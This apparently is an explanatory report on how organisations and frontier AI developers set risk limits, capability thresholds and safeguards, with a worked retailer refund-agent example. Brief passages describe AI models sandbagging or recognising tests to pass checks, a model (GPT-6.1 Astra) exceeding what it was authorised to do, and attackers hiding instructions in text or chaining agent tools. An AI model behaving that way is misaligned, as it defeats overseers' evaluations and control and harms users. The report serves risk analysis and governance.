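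Before doing the calculation, the developer should decide which point in the range of risk estimates it will use. For harm on this scale, the upper end is better, because using the middle would let the developer ignore its worst uncertainties. Using the upper end may delay some systems that are safe enough, but the developer could narrow the range by collecting better evidence, and would have a strong reason to do so.

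NIST advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely where "catastrophic risks are present" until they can manage those risks sufficiently. This advice is stricter than most of the framework, but NIST does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be for the risk to count as "present".

Most frontier developers avoid setting a limit on remaining risk directly. They instead use capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* objects that ability is only a proxy for risk. The same model is more dangerous when more groups want to misuse it, and a threshold based only on the model doesn't account for that. The paper cites recent work, including Caputo et al. (2025) and Wisakanto et al. (2025), that uses quantitative risk tiers and models of specific scenarios to make the thresholds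 more robust.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that developers state the greatest risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. It gives one developer only 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because the company's policy uses terms such as "severe harm" and "acceptable" without defining them. The company argues in its policy that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. According to the evaluation, the company will operate with some risk tolerance anyway, so it could state it.

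The reply is convincing as an argument for disclosure. Outsiders can't judge a decision to release a model if they don't know how much risk the developer was willing to take. But stating a limit doesn't make risk estimates accurate enough to enforce it, and a developer under commercial pressure could adjust uncertain assumptions until the estimated risk fell just below the limit.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise in which developers define a limit on risk, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. This seems sensible while risk estimates span a factor of 1,000. Testing whether a model has a certain ability is much more reliable than estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and the stated limit gives outsiders a way to question where the developer put the threshold.

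### Losses that fall on other people

A company that counts only its own losses can accept too much risk, even if its calculations are correct. A developer with $50 million in assets can lose no more than $50 million, even if its model causes $5 billion of damage. At an annual probability of 0.1%, the developer's expected loss is $50,000 a year, while the expected damage to everyone is $5 million. Halving the probability would save the developer an expected $25,000 a year, so it would have no financial reason to pay $1 million for a safeguard that achieved this. The same safeguard would reduce the expected damage to everyone by $2.5 million a year.

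The retailer has a milder version of the same problem. If a data breach costs it $2 million and each of its 200,000 customers an average of $20 in lost time and fraud, the customers lose $4 million in total. A safeguard that costs $45,000 a year and reduces the annual probability of a breach by one percentage point would save the retailer an expected $20,000 a year and its customers $40,000. The safeguard is worth buying only if the retailer counts its customers' losses as well as its own.

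*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, examines how other American industries have dealt with this, using the security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards, among others. The bodies that created these rules believed market forces alone would not produce enough security. For example, more than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and most of the harm from a serious attack on one could fall on them rather than on its owner.

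Such rules change a company's own calculation. Some add penalties or bad publicity for companies that neglect security, while others make compliance a condition of valuable government contracts. If the retailer were certain to be fined $3 million after a breach, the breach would cost it $5 million in total. The $45,000 safeguard would then have an expected saving of $50,000 a year, so it would be worth buying. But if the regulator caught only half of all breaches, the expected saving would fall to $35,000, and the retailer would again be better off without the safeguard.

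Weak enforcement has been a problem in several of these industries. The US office that investigates breaches of health data lost 30% of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60 investigators, while incidents and complaints rose substantially. For payment cards, independent tests found that some of the scanners used to check companies' security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. The electricity industry relied for years on voluntary standards that some companies did not fully follow. In 2005, Congress gave the body that oversees the standards the power to penalise such companies.

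Mitch and colleagues could not determine which kind of regime produces the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. Their study is therefore more useful as evidence that incentives and enforcement matter than as a guide to how strict a limit on AI risk should be.

An organisation can count other people's losses without a regulator requiring it to. The retailer could use $6 million as the cost of a breach in its calculations, although it would then spend more on security than a competitor that used $2 million.

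The retailer could also ask the people who would bear the losses. NIST recommends consulting affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Under this wording, an organisation that tolerates a lot of risk may decide it has little need to consult anyone. The retailer could instead ask a sample of customers, before it sets the limit, whether they would accept slower refunds in return for an agent that can't see their addresses.

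## Reading the thresholds that frontier developers set for themselves

Since September 2023, frontier developers have published frontier safety policies, which describe how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptable. These policies are the closest the industry has come to publicly stating its risk tolerance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

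### From a threshold to a decision

In a typical policy, the developer defines a capability threshold, tests its models against it, adds safeguards if a model reaches it, and assigns someone to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, because someone could steal the model or misuse it inside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, and the chief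 executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

Other policies leave out some of these parts. METR found that all twelve policies included safeguards for deployed models, but only nine included capability thresholds, and four described no conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

Testing also gets harder as models approach a threshold, and the result may depend as much on who is judging as on the model. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

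### What a capability threshold leaves out

Developers use capability as a stand-in for the probability of harm because they can test it before anyone gets hurt. But a capability threshold mainly concerns how much a model raises the chance that an attack succeeds, and leaves out how many people will attempt one. Suppose two models are equally good at helping with weapons, and so reach the same threshold, but one is available to 1,000 vetted researchers and the other to 100 million people. If one user in ten million would attempt an attack, the expected number of attempts is 0.0001 for the first model and ten for the second. The real gap would probably be even larger, because vetting should remove some of the people most likely to try.

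Capability also differs from behaviour. A model may be able to break into a company's network but never do so without permission, while a less capable model may ignore its instructions and try to break in. A threshold based on capability would rank the first model as more dangerous. Some models might also hide their abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and changed the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May. It published its reasons each time, and a definition that has become misleading ought to change. But frequent revisions make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model below the current threshold would have crossed an earlier version.

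### Three policies compared

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) with Version 2 of OpenAI's framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR's December 2025 comparison used Version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework. OpenAI's terms may change, because Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in. The details on security and competitors for OpenAI and DeepMind come from AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices. Its comparison predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

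| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security level sought | At least its current "ASL-3" protections; it recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry at higher thresholds | A "High" standard that names no attackers; a "Critical" standard to follow later | SL2 to SL4, depending on the threshold, as recommendations |
| Who accepts the residual risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in some cases the board and a trust | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Internal corporate review bodies |
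| If a competitor does less | Does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone | May adjust its safeguards under several conditions | May make its own adoption depend on what others do |

ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's own AI Safety Levels and does not match RAND's SL3. As AI Lab Watch explains, the ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most attackers, but neither state programmes that specifically target the company nor about ten other groups with similar resources. It also leaves out many insider threats, which SL3 is designed to address.

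In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard must cover. It argued that novices were more likely to get a model without safeguards through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that relatively few employees could steal one. AI Lab Watch suspects that the old standard was about to apply and that the company couldn't meet it. Either way, Anthropic underestimated what a single theft could do. A thief who published the weights would give everyone access to a model without filters, which the company couldn't fix as it might fix a jailbreak.

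OpenAI's competitor clause is the most specific of the three. OpenAI may change its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions stop OpenAI from quietly matching a careless competitor, though its standards could still fall a long way if the competitor's are very low.

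Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve each Risk Report, a public assessment that the company publishes every three to six months. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. The rule is sensible because managers who want to launch a product would find it convenient to argue that their rivals are just as dangerous.

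### How much twelve companies commit to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve policies in December 2025. Its 65 weighted criteria are based on practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

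The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if, for each criterion, it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve policies.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The ceiling is three times the overall median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices. Governance has the widest gap and is probably the easiest area to fix, because appointing a risk officer doesn't require new research. Yet the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

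Copying one another would help companies less with risk analysis, where even the combined best practices score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and most scored near zero for looking for risks that nobody has identified yet.

The researchers scored whether a company had written a commitment down, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. A developer with careful staff and a short policy could score below one with a long policy that its staff ignore. The scores are better evidence of how far outsiders can hold a company to its commitments than of how safe its models are. Anthropic's score of 34% is also for a policy that the company rewrote two months later.

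### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company pledged in its original policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

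Anthropic removed this unilateral pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do alone from the more ambitious safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped may no longer be able to do useful safety research.

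Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The earlier policy did allow Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and made a case for government regulation.

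The change still matters because it reverses the default. Anthropic previously would have had to publicly justify continuing without the required safeguards. It can now continue without breaking a promise, although it still has to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including the loss of its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop.

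Anthropic retained its promise to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

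Both promises depend on evidence about rivals' unreleased models or safeguards, which rivals have good reasons to keep secret. Anthropic could sincerely intend to honor both promises but never be confident enough that either one applied. It remains free to pause in any other situation, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

### SL5 and the problem of acting alone

None of the three policies sets SL5 as a target, even for models that could automate AI research. AI Lab Watch considers this very inadequate. The site estimates that a model making a developer's employees ten times as fast would roughly triple the pace of AI progress. If a rival could steal that model immediately, the developer would lose the lead that might have allowed it to slow down and work on safety.

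AI Lab Watch accepts that a company adopting SL5 alone would become less competitive. It mainly criticizes developers for not preparing enough. It wants them to start now on the parts of SL5 that take years, and to state what level they would choose if they had no competitors.

The companies argue that one developer's sacrifice does little for the public if others don't follow. DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

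A hypothetical example shows when this argument works. Three developers have equally capable models, and a hostile state has a 50% chance of stealing each one within a year. The state needs to steal only one model, and the three attempts are independent.

| Who improves their security | Chance that the state gets at least one model |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 87.5% |
| One developer, cutting its own risk to 5% | 76% |
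| All three, each cutting its risk to 5% | 14% |

A developer that acts alone pays the full price of its security, potentially tens of billions of dollars for SL5, and reduces the overall risk by only about 11 percentage points. If all three developers act, the risk falls by 73 points. But if one developer's model is far ahead, stealing a rival's model is a poor substitute for stealing the leader's, so the leader can cut the risk that matters most from 50% to 5% by itself. The companies' argument is therefore weakest for the leader.

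Anthropic has partly met AI Lab Watch's request by publishing industry-wide recommendations alongside its own plans. For models that automate AI research, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4, and controls that even a company's chief executive could not easily bypass. Its own plan includes research projects, launched by April 2026, that aim for unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers. This research could make SL5 easier to reach later, but it does not protect the weights in the meantime.

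### How Anthropic reached its research threshold

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely if the trend continues.

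"Double" means making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If better algorithms and more computing power normally improve AI ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because progress also depends on computing power.

The comparison has to hold against two baselines: the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year, but AI kept it at the earlier ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate against the first baseline, but progress would be no faster than before, so the threshold would not be met. Anthropic clarified this in July 2026 because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration. The definition may fit that purpose, but it allows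 a company to rely heavily on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the relevant part of the report with access to confidential data and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. However, it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

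With normal progress of ninefold a year, a factor of 1.97 would mean about a 76-fold improvement, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, so it would be equally defensible to put the July models just below the threshold or just above it.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration. Acting on a forecast is wise here, since an acceleration appears in the data only after the research behind it is done.

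Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR was very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence.

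Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause or to reach SL4. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats. Its plan also includes alignment assessments, externally reviewed Risk Reports and better internal attempts to defeat its own filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met a goal for those attempts in October, almost three months early. The goal required Anthropic's own testers to match or exceed the participants in its bug bounty, which is specific enough to check, but Anthropic graded the result itself.

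Anthropic soon went beyond the plan. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the training delay and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

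Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. The difference roughly indicates how much caution the company thinks it can exercise while its competitors remain free to move faster. But its decision to delay training shows that it can slow down without waiting for them.

### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI faced a similar test of its own policy in 2026. On 7 August, as Reuters reported, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra model would reach a Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it said Astra was its first model at that level.

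Under Version 2, a model can reach the Critical cyber level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI nevertheless began releasing Astra two days after the announcement. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

This was consistent with the policy, because OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a Critical model, not that it will withhold the model. OpenAI also decides for itself what is sufficient. Version 2 put off defining the Critical security standard, so outsiders can't use that version to check whether Astra's weights were secure enough.

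The requirement for safeguards during development also has a practical weakness. By the time a developer discovers a Critical capability in a trained model, it has already done much of the development. To have the safeguards ready in time, it has to predict the capability, as Anthropic tried to do for automated research.

In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Exceeding instructions is a behaviour rather than a capability, so a capability threshold would not necessarily have blocked the release. OpenAI deserves credit for the decision, since delaying a flagship product is expensive, but an outsider who had read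 only the thresholds could not have predicted it.

These decisions also affect deployers. If the retailer had planned to move its refund agent to GPT-6.1 Astra in October, it would have had to keep using its existing model. It should therefore avoid building a service that depends on its supplier releasing the next model on time. The retailer can learn very little about its own main risks from the supplier's thresholds, because a model can be far below every catastrophic threshold and still pay false refunds.

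### Safety cases

OpenAI has proposed requiring safety cases for frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The developer might argue that the model cannot cause harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. With only a threshold, a developer can proceed if its tests find no dangerous capability, even if the tests were poor. A safety case also requires the developer to explain why its tests would have found the capability if the model had it.

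Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses a similar structure to assess misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. One of its claims is that severe, hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training it actually used, and its tests of the finished models.

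Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and that each of four independent checks always passes a sound model but passes a faulty one half the time. If the model passes all four, the chance of a problem falls to about 1.5%. But if a faulty model can recognise when someone is testing it, it may pass all the checks for the same reason. In the worst case, the four checks provide no more evidence than one, and the chance of a problem is still about 11%. Anthropic lists models' awareness of tests among the limitations of its assessment.

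A safety case for training is harder to make than one for release, because the model does not exist yet. The developer has to predict its abilities from earlier models and show that the training environment would contain it even if the prediction were wrong. Someone independent also needs the power to reject the argument, because otherwise the company would decide whether its own safety case is good enough to start training.

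### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing and following its Code of Practice. For each systemic risk they identify, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities. They may also consider a model's behavioural tendencies and estimates of risk. They use these tiers to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and should proceed only if it is.

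The Code requires at least one tier above the one the model has reached. OpenAI has signed the Code and may have to extend its scale, because Critical is the highest level in Version 2 and Astra has reached it for cybersecurity. Without a higher tier, the next model could be much more dangerous and still receive the same rating.

The Code requires signatories to set a security goal that identifies the attackers their safeguards should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This is more precise than OpenAI's High standard, which names no attackers. But the Code does not set a RAND level that every developer must reach, so a company can comply with a goal well short of SL5.

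California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the models they use internally as well as those they release. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

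California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in $1 million roughly every 18 minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a major decision. Bad publicity and lawsuits might matter more.

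Penalties for breaking a company's own rules can also encourage it to write weaker ones. A developer that takes 30 hours to install a critical update has broken its framework if it promised to do so within 24 hours, but may not have if it promised to do so "promptly". Calvin complains that Anthropic created a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic says it puts legal requirements in separate documents to keep its main policy focused on catastrophic risks. Both could be true, and a company may well promise more in a document that a regulator can't enforce.

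A law could avoid this problem by setting minimum requirements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside each company, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of frontier development. Such rules would weaken the argument that being careful only lets a less careful company take the lead, at least among companies subject to the same law.

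## Choosing a level and signing off a deployment

Suppose a larger retailer wants to offer the same kind of refund agent to its two million customers. It can add no safeguards or choose one of four packages, each of which includes everything in the one before. A serious breach, in which someone steals the customer database, would cost the retailer $5 million. All the figures are invented, and the packages do not correspond to RAND's levels.

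| Option | What it adds | Yearly cost | Chance of a serious breach in a year | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $0 | 50% | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Tier A | Sign-in, a refund cap and logs | $50,000 | 30% | $1.5 million | $1.55 million |
| Tier B | Permission checks on every lookup, filters, a yearly penetration test | $200,000 | 10% | $500,000 | $700,000 |
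| Tier C | Round-the-clock monitoring by an outside firm, human review of larger refunds | $800,000 | 4% | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Tier D | The retailer's own round-the-clock security team, separate servers | $4 million | 2% | $100,000 | $4.1 million |

If the retailer wants the lowest total, it should choose B, at $700,000. If it has capped the annual probability of a serious breach at 5%, B fails and C is the cheapest tier that passes.

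ALARP, which requires a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents, also leads to C. Moving from B to C costs $600,000 and avoids $300,000 of expected loss, or $2 per dollar of loss avoided. This is below the disproportion factor of 3, so the retailer has to pay for that step. Moving from C to D costs $3.2 million and avoids $100,000, or $32 per dollar of loss avoided, so the retailer can stop at C.

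So far the retailer has counted only its own losses. If a breach also cost each customer an average of $22.50 in lost time and fraud, the total harm would be $50 million. C would then have the lowest total, at $2.8 million, compared with $5.2 million for B and $5 million for D.

The ALARP result is less clear when the customers' losses count, because the step from C to D then costs only $3.20 per dollar of loss avoided, barely over the factor of 3. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that some estimates may be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a small excess is weak evidence that a safeguard is unreasonable. The factor of 10 that HSE suggested for high risks to the public would require D. The retailer could look for a cheaper way to get part of D's protection, such as separate servers without their own security team.

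HSE also does not let companies use such a calculation to avoid established good practice. For example, the retailer could not use the table to justify leaving out a second login factor.

The tier with the lowest total of costs and expected harm is the best one, but the agent may still not be worth running. If the agent saves $4 million a year in staff time, tier C is worthwhile because it leaves a benefit of $1.2 million after $2.8 million of costs and expected harm. But if an ordinary web form could save $2 million at negligible risk, the retailer should use the form. NIST advises organisations to consider alternatives that don't use AI.

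### How far the estimates can move

Nobody could know these probabilities this precisely. By the rule of three, the retailer would need about 60 years without a breach to show that the annual probability was below 5%, and a two-week penetration test can't distinguish 4% from 10%. The next table shows which tier each rule selects if every probability is half or double the estimate. It counts only the retailer's own losses.

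| Real probabilities | Lowest total | 5% cap | ALARP with a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the estimates | B | B | B |
| As estimated | B | C | C |
| Double the estimates | B and C tie | D | C |

The cap is the most sensitive of the three rules. Complying with it costs between $200,000 and $4 million a year across this range. The lowest total is much more stable, and choosing the wrong tier adds little cost when two tiers are nearly tied.

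The retailer can also calculate how wrong an estimate has to be before the choice changes. B has the lowest total unless its breach probability exceeds 16% or a breach costs more than $10 million. Making C more effective can't change this, because C costs $800,000 even if it stops every breach, and B's total is $700,000. The retailer should therefore spend its time checking B's breach probability and the cost of a breach. Whether D's probability is 2% or 1% doesn't matter unless a breach could cost well over $50 million.

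In an example from HSE's checklist, the amount a company should spend on safety depends heavily on one such estimate. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, and its estimated probability is one in 100,000 a year. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth about £9,300. Even at 10 times that value, the company might reasonably have to spend only about £93,000. If the real probability were one in 10,000 a year, that would rise to about £930,000.

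### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, treat security spending as a sum that a company can adjust dollar by dollar. In their model, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds without further spending, and *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. After the company spends *z*, an attack succeeds with probability *S(z, v)*. The expected net benefit is

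[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. To find that point, it needs to know how quickly spending reduces the probability. Gordon and Loeb studied two classes of function:

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1

S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

In both functions, a larger α means that each dollar achieves more. Suppose the retailer's security follows the first function with β = 1, and the first $100,000 halves its expected loss of $2.5 million. The next $100,000 reduces the loss to a third of the original, and the next to a quarter. The best budget is $400,000, which leaves an expected loss of $500,000. Spending another $100,000 would reduce the loss by only about $83,000.

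That budget is 16% of the expected loss without new spending. Gordon and Loeb proved that for both classes the best budget is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of that loss. When β = 1 in the first class, the best budget never exceeds 25% of it.

*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extended the result to any log-convex function, which roughly means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. To prove this, let *R* be the expected loss that remains at the best budget *z*. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so it removes a share 1/R of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share, so the original loss must have been at least R × e^(z/R). The budget as a share of the original loss is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which never exceeds 1/e.

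For the retailer, 37% of $2.5 million is about $920,000. This limit rules out D if only the retailer's own losses are counted, but it doesn't show whether B or C is better. The 37% is a ceiling, not a recommended budget, and a retailer that aimed for it would spend more than C costs.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applies to every reasonable function. It does not. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed functions that satisfy all their conditions but call for budgets of almost 50%. They are based on

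S(z, v) = v × (1 − z/b)^k

where *b* is the amount that would eliminate the risk completely. Dropping one technical condition about smoothness allows *k* to be close to 1, and the best budget can then approach 100%. In that case, the risk falls in almost a straight line. If $2.4 million would eliminate the retailer's entire $2.5 million expected loss, each dollar would save about $1.04, so the retailer should spend nearly all of it. Hausken had already found functions that break the ceiling, but he changed more of the model's assumptions.

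The model also assumes that the company already has some security and faces no new fixed costs. This rarely holds for a company moving up a whole tier, because half a monitoring contract may provide no monitoring at night. The model further assumes that attacks don't change in response to the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that the spending recommended by the original model is often too low. The defender may even have reason to spend as much as the full potential loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that come in clusters, as happened when instructions for hijacking Instagram accounts spread on Telegram.

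Gordon and Loeb explicitly excluded catastrophic losses. A frontier developer that guards its weights against states should not use the 37% ceiling, because its loss could be catastrophic and its attacker adapts. The retailer can use the ceiling as a warning and ask for a good explanation of any proposal that exceeds it.

### What an acceptance record contains

The retailer chooses C because it wants to count its customers' losses and has set a 5% cap. C is expected to cost the retailer itself $300,000 a year more than B, but it cuts the chance of at least one serious breach in five years from 41% to 18%. Carfora and Orlando similarly argue in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics* that maximising expected net benefit is not enough for a sound decision, and they recommend also considering worst cases.

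Someone now has to accept the remaining 4%. NIST asks organisations to decide explicitly whether a deployment should proceed, to document the residual risks to users, and to make executives responsible for such decisions. It leaves the form of the record to the organisation. A page or two is enough for the retailer:

| Entry | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| System | Refund agent, first release, with the exact model version; can read the signed-in customer's orders and refund up to $50 |
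| Limit | A best estimate of no more than 5% a year for a serious breach, set on 10 January, before the tests |
| Evidence reviewed | Penetration test and retest, repeated tests with hostile text, a shutdown drill |
| Not examined | The model supplier's servers; attacks that take longer than two weeks to prepare |
| Residual risks | A serious breach, about 4% a year but possibly 8%, costing the retailer $5 million and its customers $45 million; occasional wrong refunds |
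| Accepted by | The chief executive, by name, with any objections from the security lead attached |
| Conditions | Monitoring runs at all hours; staff approve refunds above $50; the agent cannot see card numbers |
| Expiry | 12 months after launch; the refund tool switches off unless the chief executive renews the acceptance |

The chief executive needs to know what nobody examined in order to judge how much the evidence is worth, but that entry is easy to leave out because no one is responsible for work that did not happen. The record also shows that the real risk might be as high as 8%, above the cap. C would fail if the cap applied to the upper end of the range, so the record has to specify that the cap applies to the best estimate.

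NIST recommends involving assessors who did not build the system. At the retailer, this could be a programmer from another team who checks that the conditions are met on launch day. If the monitoring contract starts a month after launch, the retailer would be running something closer to B for that month, even though it signed off on C.

A frontier developer needs one acceptance before training and another before release, because someone can steal the weights as soon as they exist.

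### When to review the decision

A new model should trigger a review because the tests with hostile text were run on the old one. If the supplier updated the model every month, repeating the full $20,800 test each time would cost the retailer about $250,000 a year. The retailer could instead pay for two tester-days of hostile messages after each update, at $3,200 per update or $38,400 a year. It would then order the full test only if more of the messages succeeded than before.

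A new tool permission needs a more thorough review because tools can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the retailer lets the agent change delivery addresses. An attacker could then change a customer's address, report a missing parcel and receive the replacement. Neither the address tool nor the replacement tool allows this alone. A new source of text, such as messages from couriers, also needs review because it gives attackers another place to hide instructions.

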